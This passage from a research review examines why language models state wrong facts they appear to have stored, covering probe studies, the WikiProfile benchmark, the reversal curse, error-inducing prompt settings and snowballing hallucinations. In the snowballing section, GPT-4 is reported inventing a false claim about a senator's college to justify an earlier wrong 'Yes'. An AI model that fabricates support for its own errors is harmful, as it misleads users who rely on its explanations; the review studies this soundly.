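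Their definition begins with a question $q$ and the set $\Omega$ of all pairs that contain one correct answer $a$ and one plausible but wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. A scoring function $S$ uses the model to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. The degree of knowledge for that question is the share of pairs that $S$ puts in the right order:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

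Here $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging $K_q$ over all wordings of a question gives $K$, the degree of knowledge of the fact. A stricter measure, $K^*$, equals 1 only if every pair is in the right order in every wording. Ranking has an advantage over judging one output because it does not depend on which answer the decoding method produced. It also requires the model to favour every form of a correct answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City".

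The definition lets the researchers compare different scores for the same answers. External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. One is the probability of generating the answer, and another adjusts that probability for the answer's length. A third, called P(True), is the probability that the model responds "correct" when shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell correct from incorrect answers using the model's hidden states. If the probe ranks answers better than every external score does, the researchers conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

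The scores that Gemma-2-9B produced for the Volvo question show how far the methods can diverge.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
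| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", and it never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The probe still ranked both correct answers highest. But it scored every answer below 0.5, so judging each answer separately with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected them all, and the claim that the model knows the answer depends only on the ranking.

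The full experiment used about 1,700 test questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from facts in Wikidata. The questions were about whom a person married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician and who wrote a book. The team tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. The team added the reference answer for the 64 percent of questions where the model had not generated it, and dropped the questions, about 8 percent, where every sampled answer was correct.

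The probe beat every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average $K$ was 40 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of P(True), which was always the best external score. The gap varied widely between models and was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 percent of all questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never generated it. In 7.2 percent of questions, the probe's ranking was perfect even though no correct answer of any form appeared in the samples and the reference answer had a probability below 0.01. A random ordering would rarely do this well, since the questions about spouses had more than 200 distinct candidates on average.

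The same data show how much accuracy the model loses by not generating these answers. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2 percent of questions, and picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 percent. When the team added reference answers that were missing from the samples, the highest-scoring answer was right 32.0 percent of the time. Nobody could use that last procedure in practice, because it requires already having the correct answer.

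"Never generated" applies only to the prompt that the team used. Their definition averages over paraphrases, but they tested one wording per question to save computation, and a different wording might have produced some of the missing answers. Asking ten paraphrases of a question may reveal more than sampling one wording 1,000 times, because those samples all start from the same prompt. The team also tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters (individual weights), so the gap may be smaller or larger in bigger models.

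Recognising a correct answer on a list is also easier than producing it. Many people who couldn't name the capital of Kazakhstan would pick it out of four options, and whether they "know" it depends partly on what "know" means. Still, the result means that an HK− or confabulation label is weak evidence that the weights lack a fact.

### Does a probe read knowledge or add it?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so the knowledge it displays could come from its own training instead of the model. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that did not overlap with the test questions. For marriages, they also ensured that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. A linear classifier can't learn whom someone married from examples of other people's marriages.

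They also chose training questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model gave to the same question at a higher temperature. A probe trained on a mixture of known and unknown questions might only learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

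These steps make it unlikely that the probe supplies the facts, but it could still rely on general signs of a good answer. For example, the reference answers are names from Wikidata, while some of the model's wrong answers may be people who don't exist. A probe that scored real names higher would beat chance without any information about who married whom. *Inside-Out* compares the probe with scores based on the model's probabilities, which would not reveal this shortcut. A better control would be a classifier given only the text of the answer.

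Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show why that control matters. They had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments, then tried to predict which conclusions were correct. They measured success by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, reached 0.947 under strict grading, while a probe on the hidden states reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Short names offer fewer clues, so the shortcut is probably less of a problem for *Inside-Out*, but ruling it out would require running the comparison.

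In a second experiment, Villuri and colleagues asked models whether a given conclusion followed from its premises. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, half of which called for "NO". A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but most of the information was already in the output probabilities, so this is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" gave an AUROC of 0.887. That difference was generally larger for valid conclusions, but it always favored "YES". Raising the cut-off for answering "YES" by a fixed amount increased accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. For the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to about 0.01.

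Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is visible in the output probabilities. *Inside-Out* answers this fairly well. It compared the probe with P(True), which, like Villuri and colleagues' measure, comes from the model's scores for two possible verdicts, and the probe ranked answers better. A badly placed cut-off can't explain that result, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The two studies also tested different abilities. Judging an argument whose premises are in the prompt requires little stored information, while naming a spouse depends on it almost entirely.

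In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe needs access to the model whose knowledge is in question. They trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes used that model's own hidden states, and others used the hidden states of a different model reading the same question. If both kinds predict equally well, they are probably picking up something any model can detect, such as how obscure the question is.

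Over the full test sets of factual questions, probes on a model's own hidden states did about as well as probes on another model's for two of the three models. But models agree in whether they get a question right or wrong about 80 percent of the time, so another model's hidden states can stand in for a model's own. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes on a model's own states did better on these questions in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5 percent. They had no advantage on mathematics problems, where a model has to work out the answer instead of recalling it.

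This is the best evidence that probes read something specific to a model's own memory. But the advantage is small, and it concerns whether the model will succeed, not what the correct answer is. Neither study shows that the model uses the information a probe finds. Steering, which changes the hidden states while a model runs, can test that more directly.

### Consistency, disposition or storage

Some of these disagreements are about the meaning of "know". *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) gives the most common working definition, that a model knows a fact if it can correctly answer the corresponding question. This definition doesn't specify how many wordings of the question or how many attempts the model should get. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared how language-model researchers use the concept of knowledge with standard definitions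 from epistemology, and found inconsistencies and gaps. They also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they prefer and whether models can really be said to know anything.

One option is to say that a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly however the question is worded. A model that meets this standard is unlikely to be guessing, and philosophers have long held that a lucky guess is not knowledge even when it is true. Taken strictly, though, this definition makes it impossible for a model to hallucinate about a fact it knows, because a single wrong answer would show that it never knew the fact. People don't apply this standard to one another. Someone who forgets a colleague's name at a party and remembers it on the way home still knew the name at the party.

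On the dispositional account described in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. A model can therefore believe something despite an occasional wrong answer, and one correct answer does not establish that it does. A model that answers correctly in 13 percent of wordings has a weak disposition to give the right answer and perhaps a stronger one to give a wrong answer. Simhi and colleagues similarly treat knowledge as a spectrum of how strongly a question is associated with its answer. They study only the two ends because the causes of errors in the middle are harder to identify.

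It is hard to decide which dispositions matter. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief partly by how a person is disposed to act, and people's actions often settle what they believe when their words conflict. A man who says the ice is safe but walks around the pond probably thinks the ice is thin. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model that only converses has no comparable actions. When it contradicts itself, both pieces of evidence are text, and it isn't obvious which one represents its belief. Models that carry out tasks would give researchers more evidence.

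A third approach identifies knowledge with something stored inside the model. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge, a concept from the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that helps to cause the system's behaviour, even if nobody can read that structure off the weights. This is a weaker requirement than the one for explicit knowledge, where the system must contain a readable statement, such as a database entry. It is stronger than the one for mere conformity to a rule, which requires only that the system behave as if it followed the rule.

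Budding supports this with a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's stored association so that the Eiffel Tower was in Berlin. The model then wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. One edit changed several related outputs, as expected if they share an internal cause. On this account, a model can hallucinate about a fact it knows because the structure that stores the fact can exist without determining every answer. Critics object that such a structure may not count as knowledge, because knowing the capital of France, for instance, seems to require concepts of France and of a capital.

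Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, accepts that correct answers may justify attributing knowledge to a chatbot, but denies that the chatbot bases its conversation on that knowledge. He considers the disconnect fundamental and expects it to persist despite more data and training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the question of mental states by treating outputs as claims and asking whether the system had evidence to support them. Kim and colleagues are also cautious, describing their labels as diagnostics, not as intrinsic properties of a model.

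Whether Gemma knows that Volvo made the B58 depends on the definition of knowledge. The model answered "Volvo" in some of its 1,000 samples, so under the re-elicitation test an initial answer of "BMW" would be a semantic illusion. A consistency requirement would count the fact as unknown. Six runs of one prompt would almost certainly give the same result, because the model so rarely answered "Volvo". The probe's perfect ranking suggests that the fact is stored, but tacit knowledge in Budding's sense would also require evidence that the stored information can affect what the model writes.

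## How many factual errors concern facts the model has stored?

Calderon and colleagues looked for stored facts using only the text that models write, so they could include commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't see. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They ran it on 13 models, from the very small Gemma3-1B to Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2.

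The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Gemini-2.5-Pro picked out names, dates and other details that a reader could not easily guess from the preceding text. It then wrote the questions and used Google Search to check them for vagueness and other possible answers. The team dropped a fact if any of its questions failed, which left fewer than half of the 5,000 candidates.

One of the facts is that bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The ten questions about this fact fall into four groups.

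| Group | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Continue the Wikipedia text from just before Paterson's name, or read the same text and then answer a question about the bassist |
| Direct knowledge | 2 | Name the bassist, given the band (two wordings) |
| Reverse knowledge | 2 | Name the band, given the bassist (two wordings) |
| Recognition | 4 | Answer the four knowledge questions again, choosing from four options |

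### The encoding test and the knowledge test

Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers. A question's grade, $g(q)$, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out answers that were only partly right or impossible to judge. A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5. For a fact $f$, let $\mathcal{E}_f$ be the two encoding questions and $Q_f$ the four knowledge questions:

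$$\text{encoded:}\ \ \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f:\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known:}\ \ \forall q \in Q_f:\ g(q) > 0.5$$

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding questions, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. They require just one pass for encoding because a model that can reproduce a fact once in its original setting has probably stored it. They require all four for knowledge because reliable recall shouldn't depend on the wording or direction of a question.

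Both choices are reasonable, but together they would create a gap even if all six questions were equally hard. Suppose a model has an independent 85 percent chance of passing each question. It would count as encoding $1 - 0.15^2 \approx 98$ percent of facts but knowing only $0.85^4 \approx 52$ percent. Real results for the same fact tend to be correlated, so the effect is smaller, but some of the measured gap still comes from the counting rules.

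The team ran the knowledge questions with and without thinking, and the encoding questions only without it. This gives five knowledge profiles.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

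The model may have deduced the facts in the last profile from other facts, or the encoding questions may have missed them. This profile never contained more than about 3 percent of a model's facts.

### How much the models had stored and could recall

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models had encoded between 95 and 98 percent of the facts. Of all the facts, GPT-5 had encoded 34 percent but failed to recall them without thinking, and Gemini-3-Pro failed in the same way on 26 percent. The table gives results for eight of the models. Its last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, show the same failures as percentages of smaller groups of facts.

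| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Encoded but not known | As a share of encoded facts | As a share of facts not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98% | 72% | 26% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 34% | 35% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 36% | 39% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 66% | 30% | 31% | 87% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76% | 36% | 40% | 53% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 64% | 24% | 40% | 63% | 53% |
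| Gemma3-4B | 43% | 10% | 33% | 76% | 36% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14% | 1% | 14% | 94% | 14% |

For the strongest models, more than four in five failures concerned facts that had passed the encoding test, compared with about one in seven for Gemma3-1B. When GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro used thinking, the share of facts they had encoded but could not recall fell to 11–12 percent.

The larger Gemma models stored more facts and were also considerably better at recalling them, although Calderon and colleagues conclude from these models that scale increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its access to it. Facts that were encoded but not known fell from 94 percent of encoded facts in the smallest model to 53 percent in the largest. They rose from 14 to 40 percent of all facts because the largest model had encoded more facts.

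The main results don't depend on the cut-off of 0.5. The strongest models still passed the encoding test on nearly all facts when the cut-off was 0.99. The results also don't depend much on the grader, since a second grader using GPT-5 agreed with 98.2 percent of the verdicts in a sample of 4,160.

The requirement to answer in both directions matters more. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74 percent, but passed all four for only about 65 percent. With only direct questions, it would have missed 17 percent instead of 35 percent. About half of its measured recall problem therefore depends on counting a fact as missed when the model can state it in one direction but not the other.

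Wording had less effect on overall success rates. In 104 comparisons between questions that closely followed Wikipedia's phrasing and more natural versions, the team found no significant difference. This is compatible with the evidence that rewording can correct individual answers, because the overall rate stays the same if a new wording corrects some answers and makes as many others wrong.

### The reversal curse

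Difficulty with reversed questions was already well known. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and the description in the same order. When the description came first, the largest GPT-3 model correctly answered 96.7 percent of questions in the trained order and 0.1 percent in the reverse order. When the name came first, it correctly answered 50 percent in the trained order and none in the reverse. Given the description from one of these name-first facts, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one.

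The same team tested GPT-4 on real people. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. For a list of 1,000 celebrities, it identified parents 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When it was given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33 percent of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4 had already stated every link in the other direction, so its failures were not errors of ignorance.

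Berglund and colleagues call this result tentative because they didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained. They considered that GPT-4 might decline such questions because it had been trained to protect people's privacy. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Two later studies traced the problem to training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text. GLM reached about 80 percent accuracy on a reversed task where Llama scored zero. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks.

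Calderon and colleagues reinterpret the reversal curse as a failure of recall. Twelve of their 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. When they could choose from four options, nine models found the reverse questions easier and the other four did about equally well in both directions. They argue that a model with no link from Paterson to his band should struggle with the reverse question in either format.

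The multiple-choice options weaken this argument because they contain the name that the model failed to produce. Given "Love and Money" as an option, a model can recall the band's bassist, in the direction it learned, and match him to the Paterson in the question without needing a link from Paterson to the band. It can also eliminate Friends Again, a wrong option that the question mentions as the musicians' former band. The multiple-choice results are good evidence that the fact is stored, but they don't establish that it is stored in both directions.

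Recognising a fact also seems to take less training than stating it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight open models. For a time during training, the models could judge whether a proposed answer was right at well above chance, but could state almost none of the facts. A model that recognises a fact may therefore have only half-learned it, rather than having learned it fully and failing to retrieve it.

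The team then trained the models on altered versions of the facts. The models now stated only the new answers, but accepted both the old and new ones as correct. A model may therefore accept an answer as correct without having a single settled belief.

Davidson and colleagues saw a similar order of learning in two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, assuming that the web covers recent events and share prices most fully. The models could neither give nor verify the answers for the facts with the least coverage. With somewhat more coverage they could verify the answers but not give them, and with the most coverage they could do both. GPT-5.4 is newer than any model in the WikiProfile study, so these results suggest that more recent models also learn some facts only partly.

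### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues tested whether models make errors about obscure subjects because they never stored the facts, as researchers have often said. They compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6 percent of the popular ones, a gap of more than 21 points. The recall gap was larger than the encoding gap for ten of the 13 models, all except the three smallest Gemma models.

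Gemini-3-Pro failed on about 16 percent of popular facts and 40 percent of rare ones. Combining the two tests shows that about 19 points of this 24-point difference came from facts the model had encoded but failed to recall, and 5 points from facts it had not encoded. But the share of facts not encoded rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.5 percent, while recall failures slightly more than doubled. Missing facts could therefore account for more of the extra errors among facts rarer than any in this benchmark. Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text.

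*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a newer study, also suggests that the strongest models seldom fail completely on questions about obscure facts. It tested a range of models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which sources differ. The three strongest models failed to give any verified answer in only 2.19 to 2.65 percent of cases. But they often left out some of the documented accounts, and the best open model with more than a trillion parameters gave all of them only 52 percent of the time. Questions with several accepted answers are easier to get partly right, so these failure rates are probably lower than they would be for questions with a single answer.

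### Could the passage give the answer away?

The encoding test is valid only if models can't work out the answer from the passage. The passage about Love and Money names three of the musicians and the city where they formed the band. That narrows down who the bassist could be, though probably not enough for a model to guess Bobby Paterson. Calderon and colleagues filtered out details they considered easy to guess and turned off thinking, so that models had less opportunity to reason their way to an answer.

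Gemma3-1B encoded only 14 percent of the facts when given the same passages, so a weak model could rarely infer the answer from the text alone. But GPT-5 is much better at drawing inferences and could have used clues that Gemma missed. A stronger check would measure how often GPT-5 correctly completes equally detailed passages about events after its training.

Controlled training experiments provide firmer evidence that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model the capitals of invented countries in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." The model then produced the right capital 99.5 percent of the time when prompted with "The capital of X is", but never when prompted with the list entry "- Capital of X:".

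A second model received identical training on these capitals, but had earlier seen other facts in five different formats. It answered the list entries correctly 97.7 percent of the time, although neither model had seen that format in training. The two models had learned the capitals equally well by every measure the researchers tried, so the difference was in recall. Because the countries were invented, neither model could have inferred their capitals, which removes the main doubt about the Wikipedia passages. The experiment can't show how common such failures are in commercial models, because these models were small and their training was unusually narrow.

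### How far Wikipedia facts represent ordinary questions

Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so that even small models would have something to recall. Developers probably include Wikipedia in their training data, and many other websites repeat its opening paragraphs. The encoding rate of 95 to 98 percent therefore applies to fairly prominent, stable facts from an encyclopedia. Users also ask about local businesses, private individuals and recent events. Models have probably stored far fewer facts about these topics, so ignorance should cause a larger share of the errors.

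A faulty question can look like a recall failure, but the benchmark has too few remaining faults to explain most of the gap. The team reviewed by hand the facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 that were badly written. They then checked a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, and found errors in three.

Kim and colleagues instead tested smaller models on quiz questions. Semantic illusions made up 62 percent of the failures, or 64 percent when the team gave the models the option to answer "I don't know".

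Those shares include expressions of uncertainty. Among hallucinations alone, semantic illusions made up 63 percent before the invitation and 94 percent after it. The share rose because the models admitted ignorance on most of the questions that had previously counted as confabulations, not because they had gained knowledge. A single "I don't know" under any condition changes a question's label, so the models may still have given confident wrong answers to some of these questions under the original prompt.

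The shares come from questions the team had filtered for short, unambiguous answers. The team also used only ten paraphrases per question, and more paraphrases would probably have raised the share of semantic illusions.

Another way to look for stored facts is to give the model the start of the answer and let it continue. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer. They counted only answers with at least two tokens, because otherwise the hint would be the whole answer. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. For 13 of the 16 models, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters, it corrected between 40 and 50 percent.

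The first token of an answer is also a hint. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore gave four models both the correct first token and a wrong one that suited the question and was about as probable. The models usually changed their answer in both cases, but in 60 to 67 percent of questions they continued the correct token with more confidence. Chance would give 50 percent, so the models had some information about the right answer. But the preference is modest, and some of the corrected errors were probably guesses based on the hint.

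The team also let the models reason before answering, without a hint, and counted an error as recoverable if any of 16 attempts was correct. They found that 59 percent of Llama-3.1 8B's errors were recoverable, but only 47 percent of the larger 70B version's. In the Gemma results on WikiProfile, by contrast, the share of failures that concerned stored facts grew with model size. The difference may come from the questions. A large model answers most well-known quiz questions correctly, so its remaining errors may concern rarer facts or involve faulty reference answers.

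### What the published rates are percentages of

The studies report their results as shares of different groups. The table lists the main figures and what each study counts as evidence that the model has stored a fact.

| Study | Rate | Percentage of | Evidence that the fact is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | 26% (Gemini-3-Pro), 34% (GPT-5) not recalled without thinking | All facts tested | The model completes the fact in its original passage |
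| Calderon and colleagues | 37% of rare facts not recalled without thinking (Gemini-3-Pro) | Encoded rare facts | Same |
| Berglund and colleagues | 67% of reversed questions failed (GPT-4) | Pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent | The model states the link in the other direction |
| Gekhman and colleagues, *Inside-Out* | 9% never generated in 1,000 samples | All questions tested | A probe ranks the right answer above every wrong one |
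| Kim and colleagues | 62%, or 64% with "I don't know" invited | All failures under the original prompt | One correct answer under any condition |
| Sok and colleagues | 20–50% corrected by a hint | Errors on answers of two or more tokens | The model completes the answer from its first token |
| Sok and colleagues | 59% (Llama 8B), 47% (Llama 70B) | Errors on answers of two or more tokens | One correct answer in 16 attempts with reasoning |

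*Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) uses another denominator, the questions that models had failed to answer from memory. In 37.8 percent of these cases, the model still answered a matching recognition question correctly. If that question had four options, random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time, and only about 17 percent of the failures would involve real recognition. Simhi and colleagues use a different denominator, the questions that a model knows according to their six-answer test.

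Converting a share of errors into a share of all questions requires the error rate. If a model gets 40 percent of questions wrong and 62 percent of those errors are recoverable, then about 25 percent of all its answers are errors on facts it can produce. If it gets 10 percent wrong, the figure is about 6 percent. A better model can therefore make fewer errors on facts it knows, even if they are a larger share of its total errors.

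The percentages depend on the denominator. The same GPT-5 answers, given without thinking, can be reported as a failure to recall 34 percent of all facts or 35 percent of encoded facts, or as recall failures making up 88 percent of errors. Even with a common denominator, the studies would count different facts as stored, because they use different tests. They also use different questions and models. An 8-billion-parameter model answering quiz questions lacks far more of the facts it needs than GPT-5 does on Wikipedia's opening paragraphs.

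## Which changes of wording or context bring the error about?

A change to a prompt can turn a correct answer into a wrong one in at least three ways. It can keep the model from retrieving a fact it has stored. It can supply a competing answer, which the model then repeats or defends. It can also change how the model interprets the task, for example by asking for the answer a weak student would give. Only the first is plainly a failure of recall. In the other two cases, the model may have the correct answer available and still write something else.

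### Four prompts that provoke errors

Simhi and colleagues took the questions each model had passed in their six-answer test and asked them again in four new settings, ranked from mildest to strongest.

The mildest setting, Truthful, adds an instruction such as "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise", and it produced the Greenland error. The Persona setting adds a request for help with some very hard questions, written in the voice of one of ten characters. The Alice-Bob setting adds a story, with deliberate typos, about two students facing a difficult test on which half marks are enough to pass and guessing is better than leaving a blank. Alice, the smarter student, asks the questions and Bob answers them. The strongest setting, Snowballing, puts three other questions with plausible wrong answers before the real question, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

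The table shows the percentage of known questions that each model then got wrong.

| Setting | Gemma, TriviaQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, TriviaQA | Gemma, Natural Questions | Llama, Natural Questions | Mistral, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| Persona | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
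| Snowballing | 15.9 | 10.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 15.7 | 21.8 |

The error rates range from about 4 to about 24 percent, partly because Natural Questions produced roughly twice as many errors as TriviaQA in the milder settings. Within each question set, the rates changed fairly little until the prompt contained wrong answers.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues added ten everyday prompts, including one that begins "You are a knowledgeable assistant". Error rates ranged from 3.7 to 10.6 percent, slightly below those of the Truthful setting in most cases. A demand for accuracy, a chatty request and a routine instruction had similar effects, so the wording probably mattered little. Many of these errors may come from changing the prompt at all, including the cut from three worked examples to one.

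The Snowballing setting allows a cleaner comparison with the neutral prompt because both have three worked examples. On TriviaQA, Gemma made almost four times as many errors with Snowballing as with the student story. The researchers chose the incorrectly answered examples at random, so these generally didn't offer a competing answer to the question that followed. But they did set a pattern of wrong answers, which a base model may simply continue. The student story has a similar problem, since a realistic portrayal of Bob would include some mistakes. Errors in these two settings are therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't recall the fact.

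Different models failed on different questions, even when both knew the answers. Overlap is the number of questions both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.36 in the original study and from 0.09 to 0.16 in *HACK*, which left out the Snowballing setting. If two models each failed independently on 5 percent of questions, the expected overlap would be about 0.03, so some facts seem prone to error across models. Most failures, however, were specific to one model. They also depended on the prompt, since the overlap between two settings for the same model was only 0.29 to 0.47.

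These three models date from 2024 and have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Researchers have tested newer and larger models on triggers that arise in ordinary use, though usually with a weaker check of the models' prior knowledge.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

After making one mistake, a model may make another that supports it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this in ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The questions were whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. More than 95 percent of the time, the models answered "Yes" or "No" before giving an explanation.

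GPT-4 said that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and gave John P. Hale as the example. In a separate conversation, it said that Hale had attended Bowdoin, not Pennsylvania. Across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. The correct answer was always "no", so a general tendency to say "no" would inflate these figures.

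Only the senator questions test stored facts, because the others require calculation or reading a list in the prompt. The models answered every senator question correctly when Zhang and colleagues asked them to think step by step first, so the fact about Hale's college was probably available to GPT-4. Once GPT-4 had written "Yes", the rest of the answer had to name a senator who fit to be consistent, and the false claim about Hale supplied one. The error therefore looks more like the effect of a competing answer than a failure of recall.

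An early error seems to do much less damage when nothing later depends on it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies, then changed a fact in the first sentence and had it write the rest again. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The share of correct claims fell only from 92.0 to 91.5 percent in the second sentence, and rose from 90.8 to 91.2 percent across everything after the first sentence. The sentences after a wrong birth date don't have to justify it the way they would have to justify a wrong "Yes".

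Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports a larger effect in long answers by Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. The chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74 to 29 percent as model size increased, so in the 8-billion-parameter model a preceding error raised it from about 29 to 50 percent.

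But neighbouring claims often concern the same matter, so a model that knows little about it will produce several errors in a row even if none causes the next. The effect remained when Chakrabarti analysed only answers that contained both true and false claims. Topics on which the model gets everything wrong therefore can't explain it, but it could still come from parts of an answer that the model knows little about. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the error themselves, which makes their result better evidence about cause, although they tested only one model.

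The same difficulty affects research on conversations. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked models a series of related quiz questions. On TriviaQA, three open models gave a wrong answer 44 percent of the time after an error and 32 percent of the time after a correct answer. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns. The effect weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated. This would happen if earlier errors influence later ones only on the same topic, but also if models are worse at some topics than others. The study counted all wrong answers, so some of the errors were probably due to ignorance.

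### Short questions and long answers

A model may correctly state a date when asked for it alone but get it wrong in a longer answer. Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) measured this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They wrote 3,000 questions, five on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, and tested 16 models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. They asked each model every question separately, then asked the five questions about each topic together in one prompt.

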